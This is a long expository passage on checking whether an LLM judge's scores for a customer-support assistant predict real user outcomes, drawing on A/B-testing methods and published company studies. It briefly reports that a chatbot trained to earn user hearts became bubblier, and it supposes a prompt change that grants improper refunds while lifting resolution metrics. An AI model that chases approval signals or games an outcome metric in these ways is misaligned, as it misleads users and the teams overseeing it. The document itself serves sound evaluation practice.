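Reactions are clearer but scarce. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot gave a heart to about 0.1% of messages. At that rate, the shop would collect about 300 hearts from 300,000 replies. Reactions do carry some information. When the share of thumbs up on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 5% higher. But when Han and colleagues trained a model to earn hearts, one version received 28% more of them and became noticeably bubblier. They warn that optimizing too hard for hearts produces models that keep ending with lines such as "Bye!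 Sending Love!" Users also seldom react positively to a refusal, even a proper one, so the shop's assistant would tend to score worse when it correctly declined a late refund.

Surveys cover the whole service, but most customers ignore them. In a field experiment at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, customers rated 17% of 680,676 support chats, according to *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* by Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026). A new version can also change which customers respond, so a team should check that response rates match across the arms, as the rates did at Taobao. Gupta and colleagues describe another distortion, in which a company raises its satisfaction score by sending difficult cases and frustrated customers straight to human staff, but its assistant then resolves fewer requests.

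It helps to measure both satisfaction and resolution, because one can change without the other. When Taobao gave standard requests to an AI agent under human supervision, ratings for those requests fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale, but the share of customers who wrote again about the same issue within seven days did not change significantly. Wang and colleagues think the agent's communication style probably explains the lower ratings in chats it finished alone.

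Hand-offs to a person are easy to count but hard to interpret. *CARE* (2026), which describes a production customer-service agent, treats them as a secondary measure because passing a request to a person is sometimes right. Teams should also count actual hand-offs rather than the assistant's offers to make one. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Airbnb's test of a new support assistant, the share of replies offering to connect the user to a person fell from 9.6% to 2.5%, but the rate of actual hand-offs fell only from 8.6% to 8.2%.

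When an outcome is slow to measure, teams may be tempted to use a faster one instead. At Meta, each A/B test of engagement takes seven days, so for *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict whether a user would return within six hours. They warn that this label and the seven-day outcome measure different things, so a team has to test the link between them. A returning user is a good sign at Meta but usually a sign of a problem at a support desk. If the shop counted repeat contacts for only one day, it would miss a customer who gets a repaired blender back on day five, finds that it still doesn't work and contacts the shop again.

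The shop's seven-day resolution measure is a reasonable choice because it covers every customer and is available within about a week. But it counts necessary hand-offs as failures and misses improper refunds, so the shop also needs other measures, including a financial one.

### Three ways to compare the judge with users

The simplest comparison matches the judge's verdict on each conversation with what that customer did next. Suppose the judge grades 1,000 live conversations:

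| | Renewed contact | No renewed contact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge passed it** | 114 (15%) | 646 | 760 |
| **Judge failed it** | 96 (40%) | 144 | 240 |
| **Total** | 210 (21%) | 790 | 1,000 |

The judge's verdict is informative, because customers are far more likely to come back after a fail than after a pass. But 114 of the 210 renewed contacts (54%) follow a pass, because passes outnumber fails by more than three to one. If the shop followed up only the conversations that the judge failed, it would miss over half of the customers who come back.

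The gap between 15% and 40% could come entirely from the difficulty of the requests. Suppose that 10% of customers with easy requests and 50% of those with difficult ones write again, whatever the judge's verdict. If difficult requests make up one-eighth of the passes and three-quarters of the fails, the rates come out as follows:

- After a pass: 7/8 × 10% + 1/8 × 50% = 15%
- After a fail: 1/4 × 10% + 3/4 × 50% = 40%

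In that case, even if the shop rewrote its prompt until every reply to a difficult request passed, half of those customers would still write again.

Impatient customers can have the same effect. They give fewer details, which makes a good reply harder to write, and they come back sooner whatever reply they get. Other cases hide a real link, such as when a customer returns to argue with a correct refusal.

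The shop can compare passes and fails within one type of request, such as parcel tracking, to remove some of the difference in difficulty. It can't do the same for customers' patience, which it doesn't record. The comparison is most useful for finding conversations to read. The 114 passes where the customer contacted the shop again may include cases of missing facts, judge errors, and customers who had another question.

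A stronger comparison holds the item fixed and varies its wording. Upworthy, a news site, randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article and recorded which one drew more clicks. Schultzberg used its archive to compare a judge's ratings with readers' choices. The shop could do this with two wordings of its standard message about returning a parcel, because customers who see either message have the same kind of request and the shop can assign the wordings at random. But the result would apply only to that message, whereas a new version of the assistant changes thousands of replies, how fast it responds, and when it involves a person.

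To judge a whole version for release, the shop needs an A/B test of that version, which takes far more data. A thousand conversations give a thousand pairs of verdict and behaviour, whereas an A/B test with 20,000 customers gives only one pair, the version's effect on the judge's score and its effect on the outcome. The pairs from individual conversations still can't replace the A/B test. Schultzberg proved that a judge's score can fully account for the outcome among the users within each test and still fail to predict which changes help, and that the reverse is also possible.

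### Setting the rules before the test

The shop should write down its main outcome, its guardrail metrics and its decision rule before it sees any results. A guardrail metric is one that the team watches for harm but isn't trying to improve with the change. Rydberg (2026) warns in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point* that a team that decides what counts as harm after seeing the results will find a way to excuse whatever happened.

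In *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) set out the rule that Spotify uses. It recommends a release when four conditions hold:

1. At least one measure that the team hoped to improve gets significantly better.
2. Every guardrail stays within a margin chosen in advance.
3. No measure gets significantly worse.
4. The experiment passes checks on its own validity.

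A change passes a guardrail only if the test rules out more harm than the shop will tolerate. Suppose the shop will tolerate a rise of up to 10 cents per customer in refund costs. The test finds a rise of 3 cents, with an interval from a fall of 5 cents to a rise of 11. The rise is not statistically significant, but the change still fails because the interval includes rises above 10 cents. Without this condition, a team could pass its guardrails by collecting too little data to detect harm.

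Each guardrail also adds a chance of rejecting a good change. If the shop has one main outcome and three guardrails, and each test has an 80% chance of passing a good change, that change passes all four only 41% of the time if the tests are independent. Schultzberg and colleagues show that guardrails don't need a stricter significance level, because the change must pass all of them, but they do need more statistical power. Raising each of the four tests to 95% power guarantees at least 80% power overall.

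Rydberg is less strict and treats a failed guardrail as a reason to investigate, not an automatic veto. That is sensible when a guardrail turns out to measure something unimportant. But the calculated error rates hold only if the team follows its rule, so the shop should record each exception and the reason for it.

### Assigning customers and checking the arms

The shop should assign each customer, rather than each conversation, to one of the two arms. Otherwise, a customer might get a poor answer from the old version on Monday and complain to the new one on Wednesday, and the shop could not measure renewed contact cleanly in either arm.

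Assigning by customer does not prevent all leakage between arms. At Taobao, workers who supervised the AI agent also handled other chats themselves, and ratings for those chats rose by 0.09 points. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the workers having more attention to spare. Alibaba's experiment could detect this effect because it assigned workers to the arms. If both arms of the shop's test share one team of human staff and the new assistant lightens their load, customers in the old arm will benefit too, and the measured difference will be smaller than the assistant's true effect.

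Once the test is running, the shop should compare the number of customers in each arm with the planned split. A gap too large to be due to chance, which analysts call a sample ratio mismatch, usually means something has gone wrong. *How to Measure Your App* (2020) lists faulty assignment and lost data among the causes. Microsoft found such mismatches in about 6% of its A/B tests.

Suppose the shop plans an even split but counts 9,900 customers in the old arm and 9,300 in the new one. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 60,000 tests. The shop investigates and finds that the new version is slower, and that 600 customers closed the chat before the system recorded them. If 60% of customers in both arms got their request resolved, and none of the missing 600 did, the new arm would show 5,940 resolutions among 9,300 recorded customers, or 63.9%. The missing records alone would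 create an apparent gain of almost four points. The shop has to fix the fault and restart the test, because it doesn't know how the missing customers differ from the rest and so can't repair the result by adjusting the total.

### How many customers and how long

In the 1,000 conversations above, 210 customers wrote again. If another 190 conversations ended in a hand-off with no renewed contact, the assistant resolved the other 600, or 60%. The shop wants to be able to detect a rise to 62%.

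A common rule of thumb for the number of users in each arm, which Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023) explain in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, is

n = 16σ² / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting and σ² is the variance of the outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome with rate p, the variance is p(1 − p), so the shop needs

16 × 0.60 × 0.40 / 0.02² = 9,600 customers per arm

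The 16 comes from the usual choices of a 5% significance level and 80% power, so a true rise of two points would give a significant result four times in five. A slightly more exact formula gives about 9,340 customers per arm. With three guardrails, the main outcome needs 95% power, which would take about 15,500. Halving δ quadruples the requirement, so detecting a one-point rise at 80% power would take 38,400.

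The formula assumes that observations are independent. If the shop assigns customers but counts conversations, it breaks this assumption, because one customer's conversations tend to be similar. In a simulation by Zhou and colleagues with about five sessions per user, the simple formula gave a sample size of 1,472 sessions per arm, but the test needed 2,246. In one real case, a test planned for one week needed four. The easiest solution for the shop is to count only each customer's first request during the test.

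One stage of Airbnb's test had too few users to give a clear result. With about 1,330 users in each arm, the share who solved their problem without human help rose by 5.1 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from −2 to +12, which is compatible with slight harm or a very large gain. Zhao and colleagues treated this result as only a hint. A larger stage of the test found a smaller but well-measured gain.

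With 300,000 requests a week, the shop could enrol 19,200 customers in about half a day. It should enrol for at least a full week, though, because people who write on a Tuesday morning may have different problems from those who write on a Sunday. It must then wait seven days for the last customers' outcomes. Nubank launches more cautiously, starting each new variant at 1% of traffic. If the shop sent 1% of its requests to each arm, it would need more than three weeks to enrol 9,600 customers in each.

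Stopping the test as soon as the result looks good makes a false positive more likely. If the shop checked its results ten times at even intervals and stopped at the first significant difference, a change with no effect would appear to have one about 19% of the time, instead of 5%. Sequential tests let a team stop early without this problem because they set a stricter standard for early results. Rydberg recommends them for catching harm quickly. He also says that adjusting for how users behaved before the test can roughly halve the sample needed, although this would help the shop little with first-time customers.

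### What these tests catch

As a rough guide to what to expect, about 12% of Spotify's A/B tests end with the company releasing a change that improved something, according to Spotify Engineering. Spotify's *Beyond Winning* explains that this figure comes from the two parts of the company that run about 80% of its experiments. Many of the changes are technical updates that should not affect users' behaviour, and Spotify counts a restarted test as a new one, so the figure doesn't measure how often ideas fail.

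About 64% of the tests produce what the company calls learning, meaning that the test was valid and found an improvement, found harm, or had enough data to show that any effect was small. The other 36% were set up incorrectly, had too little data or ended early, even though the company has a dedicated platform for experiments.

Spotify's 42% rollback rate is harder to interpret because Rydberg describes it in two ways. Like Spotify Engineering, he first attributes all these rollbacks to harm in secondary measures, but he later describes the same 42% as changes that "either didn't improve the target metric or degraded something else". Under the wider definition, the share that guardrails stopped could be well below 42%. It is probably still large because *Beyond Winning* also reports that effects at Spotify skew negative. Years of work have used up the easy improvements, but a bug can still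 make things worse.

A harmful change could easily look like a success. Suppose a new prompt makes the assistant grant improper refunds in an extra 1% of requests, at an average of $40 each. Resolution would rise because happy customers don't write again, but the shop would lose $120,000 a week. A guardrail on refund costs would catch this.

A low success rate also makes each success less certain. If 100 of 1,000 changes help and the other 900 do nothing, tests with 80% power would find 80 of the 100, but chance would also make about 23 of the useless changes look like improvements. More than a fifth of the apparent successes would be false. The shop should therefore repeat a test when the result is surprising and the change is expensive to keep.

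### Scoring both arms with the judge

After the test, the shop can run its judge on conversations from both arms, as Spotify Engineering recommends. It can then compare the difference in judge scores between the arms with the difference in outcomes, using the same period and the same kinds of customer. Small differences in how the judge receives the two sets of conversations could themselves create a difference in scores.

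1. Draw a random sample of customers from each arm, including those whom the assistant handed to a person. If the shop left out hand-offs, a version that passed on all its difficult requests would get credit for answering only easy ones.
2. End each transcript at the assistant's last reply. Otherwise the judge may base its verdict on the customer's thanks or complaints and not on the reply.
3. Remove version names and anything else that identifies the arm, then shuffle the two samples together.
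4. Grade everything with the same model, prompt and order records, in one run. If the shop graded the old arm in March and the new arm in April, a change to the judge model in between could look like a change in the assistant.

The judge can still make different errors on each version's style when the label is hidden. Schultzberg notes that this is as true of live conversations as of stored examples, so the shop still needs its experts to grade conversations from both arms.

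The sample for the judge has to be larger than the one for the user outcome. The shop's judge has a J of 0.70, so a two-point rise in the share of good replies would raise its pass rate by only 1.4 points. By the same rule of thumb, detecting that rise would take about 14,900 conversations per arm. If the shop scored only 2,000 per arm, the margin of error on the judge effect would be 2.6 points, nearly twice the 1.4-point effect.

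Schultzberg also points out a subtler problem with scoring the same customers whose outcomes the shop measures. If the new arm happens to get a few more parcel-tracking requests, its pass rate and resolution rate will both rise. The judge and the customers will then seem to agree, even though the assistant is no better. Over many tests, this would make the judge look like a better predictor of user outcomes than it is. The shop has enough customers to avoid this by randomly splitting each arm in two, using one part for the judge's scores and the other for the user outcome.

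## What published comparisons of judges and users have found

Few companies have published a comparison of an LLM judge's scores with what users did. Netflix, Nubank and Amazon report that outputs their judges rated higher also did better with users. Two studies that tried models on hundreds of past A/B tests found much weaker links. The studies' designs differ greatly, and some of the most impressive numbers are little evidence of how good the judge is.

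### Score differences in everyday use

Netflix usually keeps several synopses for each show, and its judges grade them on tone, clarity, precision and factual accuracy. The company compared these grades with two measures of viewing. The take fraction is how often members who see a synopsis start watching the show, and the abandonment rate is how often they stop soon afterwards. Netflix treats both as early signs of whether members will keep their subscriptions, because its A/B tests support that link.

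Netflix compared synopses of the same show, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Evaluating Netflix Show Synopses with LLM-as-a-Judge*, a summary of the company's post. A comparison across the whole catalogue would mislead, because a famous show attracts viewers even with a bad synopsis. When the LLM judge scored one synopsis higher than the show's others, more members tended to start watching and fewer abandoned it. Scores for clarity and precision were especially predictive, and a weighted combination of all the criteria also predicted viewing.

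This suggests that the judges detect something that matters to viewers. But the data are observational, and Netflix acknowledges that it lacks "clean, experimental variation" in the judges' scores. The company personalises the promotional material that members see, so a thriller's clearest synopsis might go mostly to thriller fans, who would start watching more often whichever synopsis they saw. To rule this out, Netflix would have to show high-scoring and low-scoring synopses of the same show to randomly chosen members.

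The sysdesign-wiki summary gives no effect sizes. With hundreds of thousands of synopses, a link can be statistically significant but too weak to help choose between two synopses of the same show. Even a modest link could be useful to Netflix, though, because the judges can grade a synopsis weeks or months before a show debuts, when there are no viewers to measure.

### Successive versions of a support agent

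Nubank's results are the closest to the shop's situation. Gupta and colleagues compared versions V0 to V10 of an agent that answers customers waiting for a bank card. Small OpenAI models judged whether each conversation failed on criteria such as checking the delivery data. The main user outcome was transactional net promoter score (tNPS), the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would warn others off it. Customers were surveyed straight after the conversation.

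Versions with fewer judged failures had higher satisfaction. V8 and V10 cut the average failure rate by about 20 to 25 percentage points compared with V0 and had the highest satisfaction, up to 37 points above V0. V6 barely reduced the failure rate or changed satisfaction. The share of customers who solved their problem without help from a person also rose, by up to 29 points.

With only ten comparisons against a baseline, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.62 to 0.98 even if the correlation were 0.9 and every version were an independent test. The versions were not independent, because Nubank kept adding to the same agent. V0 could only search help articles and transfer the customer to a person. Later versions gained step-by-step procedures, card tracking, the ability to send a replacement card, and limits on wordiness. An agent that can replace a lost card will fail fewer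 of the judges' checks and please more customers, so the number of tools in each version would probably have correlated with satisfaction too.

V6 is useful evidence because it broke the upward trend on both measures. A stronger analysis would test whether larger changes in judge score from one version to the next came with larger changes in satisfaction.

Nubank also used the judges' scores to drop unpromising versions before launch, so the results could not show whether customers would have liked a version the judges rejected. The shop would have the same problem if it released only the versions that scored well with its judge. To find good versions that the judge had wrongly rejected, it would have to give a small share of customers some versions that scored badly but were safe to use.

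In one of the changes, Nubank taught the agent to detect frustrated customers and pass them to staff. Because Nubank measures satisfaction with the agent and with staff separately, this may have raised the agent's score just by removing unhappy customers from its group. That probably doesn't explain most of the gain, because the agent was also resolving many more requests by itself.

The cleanest comparison was between two versions of the agent that differed mainly in the underlying model. The judges found lower failure rates for the GPT-5 version than for the GPT-4.1 version on every criterion except conciseness, and the GPT-5 version also did better with customers. This supports the judges, but it is only one pair of versions.

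Gupta and colleagues also report results for other Nubank agents, and these show how hard it is to convert a judge score into a user outcome:

| Agent | Fall in judged failures | Change in tNPS | Change in self-service rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card delivery | About 20–25 points on average in the best versions | +37 points | +29 points |
| Debt management | 3.5 points | +40 points | +2.9 points |
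| Credit limits | 15.0 points on using account details, 11.3 on empathy | +4.5 points | +7.5 points |

The debt agent's judge score improved by far the least, but its satisfaction rose the most. The agents started from different baselines and had different judges, so the rows aren't directly comparable. Still, a team that used one agent's results to work out how much satisfaction rises with judge score would have badly mispredicted satisfaction for another.

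### Simulated customers at Nubank

A second Nubank paper, *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026), examined whether a team could have its judges grade simulated conversations before releasing a new version to customers. The simulations came from Snowglobe, a program in which a language model plays the customer and invented data replace the bank's records. The judges graded 1,000 real and 250 simulated conversations for each of four released versions of the card-delivery agent.

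The versions' failure rates in simulation had a correlation of 0.74 with their failure rates in real conversations. Both sets of conversations gave the same best and worst versions, and five of the six possible pairs came out in the same order. With only four versions, a random order would match at least that well one time in six. The simulated customers were also much more talkative. In 89% of real conversations the customer wrote 50 words or fewer in total, compared with 22% of simulated ones.

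This part of the study does not measure user outcomes. It compares the judges' scores on simulated conversations with their scores on real ones, so a judge that consistently rewarded the wrong thing could still do well.

The paper reports two live A/B tests. Before the first test, a judge checked simulated conversations with a new card-management agent for unnecessary transfers to staff. The judge found them in 16.0% of conversations with the agent's fifth version, down from 22.4% with its first version. In the first live test, tNPS was 36.69 points higher for the new agent than for the control, with a 95% interval from 32.81 to 40.57, and the self-service rate was 4.9 points higher.

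However, the control was the older card-delivery agent, which handled a narrower range of requests, while the judge had compared the fifth version of the new agent with its first. Because the 6.4-point improvement in the judge's score and the 36.69-point gain in satisfaction measure different changes, the judge's result doesn't show how much of the satisfaction gain came from simulation.

For the second test, Nubank screened 29 configurations of freely downloadable models in more than 16,000 simulated conversations and chose Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The judges' results for it were mixed:

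| What the judges checked | Existing model's failure rate | Qwen's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering the right information from the customer | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Reissuing a card correctly | 25.2% | 25.4% |
| Looking up the card's status | 2.4% | 35.2% |
| Completing the conversation | 37.6% | 22.6% |

A simple average would have favoured the existing model, at 17.2% against 20.9%. The team chose Qwen anyway and revised its prompt to reduce failures in looking up information. In the live test, the self-service rate rose by 8.82 points, and satisfaction did not change significantly. Screening helped the team find a good candidate and a fault to fix, but the decision also depended on people's judgement of which failures they could repair.

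The four versions in the simulation study came from the development programme that Gupta and colleagues describe, so the two papers do not independently confirm each other.

### Live tests of a single change

Amazon ran a live test of two methods for recommending beauty and personal-care products after a judge had compared them (Liu, Regulagedda and colleagues, 2026, *SAER*). One method suggests products that other customers often buy together, and the other suggests products with similar descriptions. For a customer who has bought a curling iron, the first might suggest a heat-protection spray and the second more curling irons.

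The judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, received a customer's purchases from the past six months, along with recent searches and browsing. It chose between two lists of ten products, one based on products bought together and the other on similar descriptions. To reduce the effect of position, it made each comparison twice with the lists in opposite orders, and a changed verdict counted as a tie. Across 200 customers, the judge chose the bought-together list in 51.5% of cases and the similar-description list in 33.0%, with ties in the rest.

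Amazon then randomly assigned customers to the two methods for four weeks. Customers favoured the same method as the judge, clicking on 0.619% of bought-together recommendations and 0.523% of the others, a relative increase of 18.4%.

The test shows which method drew more clicks, but it provides only one observation of the judge's ability to predict a winner, and a coin toss would have been right half the time. A team would need about 30 such tests to distinguish a judge that picks the better version 75% of the time from a coin toss. Liu and colleagues also point out the limits of relying on one experiment, and add that customers and the judge may have preferred the same method for different reasons, since the judge read only text and customers also saw pictures. Clicks are also a weaker sign of benefit than purchases that customers keep.

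The two methods were also very different. A judge that can tell them apart may not be able to choose between two settings of the same method, which most teams need to do more often. However, the judge produced its preference in about 30 minutes for $28, so it could be worthwhile as a first filter even if it were only moderately accurate.

Netflix's test of recommendation explanations involved tens of millions of members but provides even less evidence about the judge. For five weeks, Kong and colleagues showed one group of mobile users explanations that the judges had passed and a control group none. Viewing of titles new to the member rose by 0.2%, and sessions in which the member found something to play rose by 0.3%. These are relative changes, so if members had found something to play in half of all sessions, that share would have risen from 50% to 50.15%.

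The result is good evidence that adding these explanations helped. It doesn't show that higher judge scores help more, because both of the following situations would have produced it:

| | No explanation | Explanations without a judge | Explanations the judge passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the judge adds nothing | Baseline | +0.3% | +0.3% |
| If the judge is essential | Baseline | No gain | +0.3% |

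Netflix measured only the outer two columns, which are the same in both rows. To find out whether the judge mattered, it would have needed a third group shown the writing model's unchecked first drafts. That test would probably have to be larger. If the judge accounted for half the gain, measuring its contribution as reliably would take about four times as many members in each group. Netflix would also have to show some members explanations it believed were bad.

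Kong and colleagues say that close agreement between judge and people is necessary for explanations to benefit members, but not sufficient. Their view that agreement is not sufficient is sensible, and it is why they ran the test. Whether agreement is necessary remains untested, because no group saw explanations from a judge that agreed poorly with people.

### Predicting clicks on headlines

Large collections of past A/B tests allow a fairer check, because a researcher can compare a model's predictions with many results. For example, the Upworthy Research Archive contains 32,487 randomised headline tests that the news site ran from January 2013 to April 2015, with views and clicks for each headline.

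In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) used the archive to ask whether a model could replace the readers. They removed tests affected by a known fault in the randomisation and kept the two most-viewed headlines from each remaining test, provided both had at least 100 views. In 417 tests, only one of the two headlines was phrased as a question. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to predict each headline's click rate among Upworthy's typical Facebook readers of the time, and averaged ten answers per headline.

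The model was predicting, not grading a headline against written criteria, so it was not a judge in the usual sense. But the statistical problem is the same, because a team would be using a model's number in place of people's behaviour.

Real readers' click rate was 0.116 percentage points lower for question headlines. The model also predicted a drop, but one only 39% as large. Persson and colleagues then tried to correct the predictions by calibration, which means learning from past tests what click rate usually follows a given prediction. The calibration also used the headline's length, the week, and the number of headlines in the test.

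| Source of the estimate | Effect of a question headline, in percentage points | Share of the readers' effect |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | −0.116 | 100% |
| Raw model predictions | −0.045 | 39% |
| Linear calibration | −0.056 | 48% |
| Random forest | −0.079 | 68% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% |

The last two methods are flexible machine-learning models that combine many decision trees. Persson and colleagues say these methods close the gap, meaning that chance could explain the remaining difference from the readers' result. The estimates still missed about a third of the effect.

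### When a model's number can stand in for users

Persson and colleagues show that a model does not have to reproduce people's behaviour exactly, because calibration can correct predictions that are always too high or too low, as long as two conditions hold.

**Surrogacy** means that once a team knows the model's score, knowing which version produced the output gives no further help in predicting what users will do. Let Y be the user outcome, Y* the model's score, W the version and X other known facts, such as the headline's length. For estimating an average effect, the condition is

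E[Y | W, X, Y*] = E[Y | X, Y*]

E stands for the average. In the headline study, question headlines should have the same average click rate as other headlines with the same prediction, length and so on. If readers click less on the questions, the prediction leaves out something about them that affects clicks. The condition would fail for the shop if a new version of its assistant also replied in two seconds instead of ten. Customers might be happier with the speed, but a judge that reads only the text would give the same score.

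**Comparability** means that the judge's score relates to the user outcome in the same way in the calibration data and in the new setting. The calibration data must also include scores and cases similar to those in the new setting. Suppose the shop uses parcel-tracking requests to learn how judge scores relate to renewed contact, then applies the result to disputed charges. A customer with a disputed charge may write again even after an excellent reply, so predictions based on parcel-tracking requests would be wrong.

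If both conditions hold, the team can convert every score into an expected user outcome, written μ(X, Y*), and subtract one version's average from the other's:

estimated effect = average μ for the new version − average μ for the old version

Random variation in the model's answers can spoil this calculation. With linear calibration, and under some simplifying assumptions, the estimated effect shrinks by a factor of

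R = V / (V + σ²/K)

where V is the variance of the real differences between the model's typical scores, σ² is the variance of its random errors, and K is the number of answers averaged. If V and σ² are equal, one answer per headline recovers half of the effect, while ten recover about 91%. In the Upworthy study, most of the benefit came from the first few answers.

Persson and colleagues also attribute the shortfall in the raw predictions to this noise. This explanation is less convincing, because random errors tend to cancel out in a simple average over 417 tests. The model's predictions probably also understated how much readers disliked question headlines.

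### Why linear calibration failed the test

A team can partly check surrogacy on past experiments. Persson and colleagues fitted each calibration on the earliest 80% of the question tests and predicted click rates in the remaining 84. If surrogacy holds and the calibration is sound, the prediction errors should average close to zero.

Linear calibration underestimated real click rates by 0.20 percentage points, which is 3.8 standard errors from zero. The random forest overestimated them by 0.08 points, and the gradient-boosted trees underestimated them by 0.07 points. Both of these errors were within about 1.6 standard errors of zero, so those two methods passed.

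Linear calibration assumes that equal increases in the model's prediction correspond to equal changes in the actual click rate. Suppose readers click equally often on headlines with predicted click rates of 0.5% and 0.8%, but much more often on those with a predicted rate of 1.2%. A straight line can't fit that pattern, but decision trees can, because they can treat the three groups separately. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, a plainer account of the research, also describes the linear method as too rigid.

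Passing the test is weak evidence that the flexible methods are accurate. Their standard errors were about 0.05 points, so a method with an average error of almost 0.1 points could have passed, and that is nearly as large as the 0.116-point effect of a question headline. The error would cancel out in a comparison of two headlines if it affected both equally, but not if it mainly affected questions.

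A calibration can also hold for past changes and fail for a new kind of change. If Upworthy had started putting emojis in headlines, tests of question headlines could not have shown whether the model could predict readers' reactions. Persson and colleagues conclude that human data are still necessary for new kinds of change, which are also where replacing an A/B test would save the most.

They did check whether the model had memorised the archive. Given the first four words of each of 300 headlines, it reproduced very little of the rest. This makes direct recall unlikely, although its training data could still have included general discussions of which Upworthy headlines worked.

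### Predicting which web page wins

Companies also sell models that they say can predict the winner of an A/B test from pictures of the two web pages. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) tested one of these models at Squoosh, the company that makes it. Squoosh preregistered many of the experiments, fixing the hypotheses and the rules for interpreting the results before collecting the predictions.

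The tests came from the case library of an agency that redesigns websites to increase purchases, sign-ups and similar actions. Of 337 tests with a recorded winner, the changed page won 257, or 76%. Agencies build changes they expect to work and like to publish their successes, so this imbalance is common. According to Dooskin, always choosing the changed page would be right 75–85% of the time on curated catalogues like this one.

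A rule that always favours the new version contains no information about any particular page, so its Cohen's kappa is zero. It would also be a poor guide to everyday product decisions. Dooskin cites figures from Google and Bing, where only 10–20% of experiments improved their main measure. If the shop checked its judge only against changes it had already released because they did well, a judge that followed this rule would look excellent.

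Squoosh's judge, Gemini 3 Flash, compared screenshots of both pages and voted 16 to 20 times per test, with the order of the screenshots varied. Its agreement with the recorded winners of 330 tests was slightly better than chance (kappa 0.141, 95% interval 0.034 to 0.248). But many of the recorded winners were doubtful, because 148 of the 336 results that Dooskin checked were not statistically significant. On the 150 tests with significant results, kappa was 0.108 and its interval included zero.

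Dooskin suggests that the judge and the agency share conventional beliefs about good web design, so they agree even when a test had no clear result. The drop from 0.141 to 0.108 is too small to show this, given the width of the intervals. Two other findings support the explanation better. On 159 tests, Gemini 3 Flash and the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro had a kappa of 0.74 with each other, but each had a kappa of only about 0.2 with the recorded results. When 15 experienced practitioners judged 50 tests with significant results, their average kappa with each other was 0.53, but their kappa with the real winners was −0.03, no better than guessing.

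The judge did better when it could decline to answer. Squoosh counted the judge's choice only if the winning page led by at least 60% of the votes, such as 16 to 4. This left about half of the tests, and kappa rose to 0.311 on those with significant results, with an interval from 0.025 to 0.555. This was the best of four settings Dooskin compared, so some of the improvement may be luck.

A preregistered follow-up used the strictest setting, which required a unanimous vote. Among 109 tests outside the original calibration set, the judge was unanimous on 33:

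| | Changed page won | Original page won |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge chose the changed page** | 25 | 2 |
| **Judge chose the original page** | 6 | 0 |

The judge was right 76% of the time, but always choosing the changed page would have been right 94% of the time. Kappa was −0.10, and the judge was wrong every time it chose the original page. Squoosh had decided in advance that so few cases could not give a conclusive answer, and estimated that it would need about 140 unanimous verdicts, so the result is inconclusive.

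The judge had also been unanimous on 31 of these tests in an earlier run, and it made the same choice in both runs on all 31. More votes from the same model mostly repeat the same choice. Dooskin calculates that 16 votes carried about as much independent information as two.

These results show that a judge's verdicts can be confident and consistent but have little connection with what users do. They don't show that judges are useless for customer support. Predicting a winner from screenshots is hard even for people who test web pages for a living, whereas the shop's judge can compare a reply with a written policy.

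### Older models and unpublished results

All the judges and prediction models named in these studies are now older models. Persson and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini (2024) and Nubank used GPT-4.1-mini (2025), both small, cheap models from OpenAI. Amazon used Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Squoosh used Gemini 3 Flash, which are both more capable. Netflix does not name the models behind either of its judging systems.

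Newer models may predict user behaviour better, particularly where older ones misunderstood a conversation or a page. But Squoosh found that Gemini 3.1 Pro cost nearly three times as much as Flash and was about as accurate. A better model also can't account for facts missing from its input, such as the pictures that Amazon's shoppers saw.

In most of these studies, companies describe their own systems and choose what to publish. Kong and colleagues report only the measures they considered most relevant to helping members discover titles. If Netflix had looked at 20 measures that the explanations did not affect, it could expect about one to reach the usual significance level by chance. Nubank's simulation paper has two co-authors who work for Guardrails AI, which makes Snowglobe. Squoosh also has an interest in its own product, but its paper is more credible because it reports the company's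 failed experiments and labels its best result as exploratory.

Outside researchers can repeat the Upworthy analysis because the archive is public. They can't do the same with Nubank's conversations or Netflix's viewing records, and Squoosh's agreement with the agency prevents it from releasing the web-page tests.

Selective publication could make a useless judge look good. Suppose 20 companies each compare such a judge with the result of one A/B test. About ten will find that the judge picked the winner, by chance. If only those ten publish, readers will see ten successes and no failures.

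## Deciding which changes can ship without an A/B test

The shop needs about two weeks to run an A/B test but only hours to grade a new version with its judge. It would save a lot of time by shipping some changes (releasing them to every customer) based on the judge's score alone. In his October 2026 paper, Schultzberg works out what a company would need to know to do this at a controlled risk.

The company first chooses the risk it will accept, such as 10%. It then needs the probability that a change with the measured judge effect fails to help users. If that probability is 10% or less, the company ships the change. If it is 90% or more, the company drops the change. Otherwise, the company runs an A/B test.

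The shop has to estimate these probabilities from its past changes, by checking how often better replies led to more resolved requests. The golden set can't provide them because it covers only the quality of single replies.

### What a record of past changes can show

Suppose the shop has tested six changes and measured each one's judge effect and outcome effect. The table shows two possible sets of results, in percentage points. The last column contains the same six outcome effects as the column before it, in a different order.

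| Change to the assistant | Judge effect | Outcome effect, record A | Outcome effect, record B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper model | −3 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| Shorter replies | −1 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| Longer greeting | 0 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| Warranty reminder | +2 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Parcel-tracking link | +3 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| Access to order records | +5 | +0.4 | 0.0 |

In record A, changes that raised the judge's scores more also tended to help customers more. The correlation is 0.93. Its square, R², is 0.87, so a straight-line fit on the judge effects accounts for 87% of the variation in outcome effects. In record B, R² is almost exactly zero. For example, giving the assistant access to order records stops improper refunds, but the customers it now correctly refuses write back to argue.

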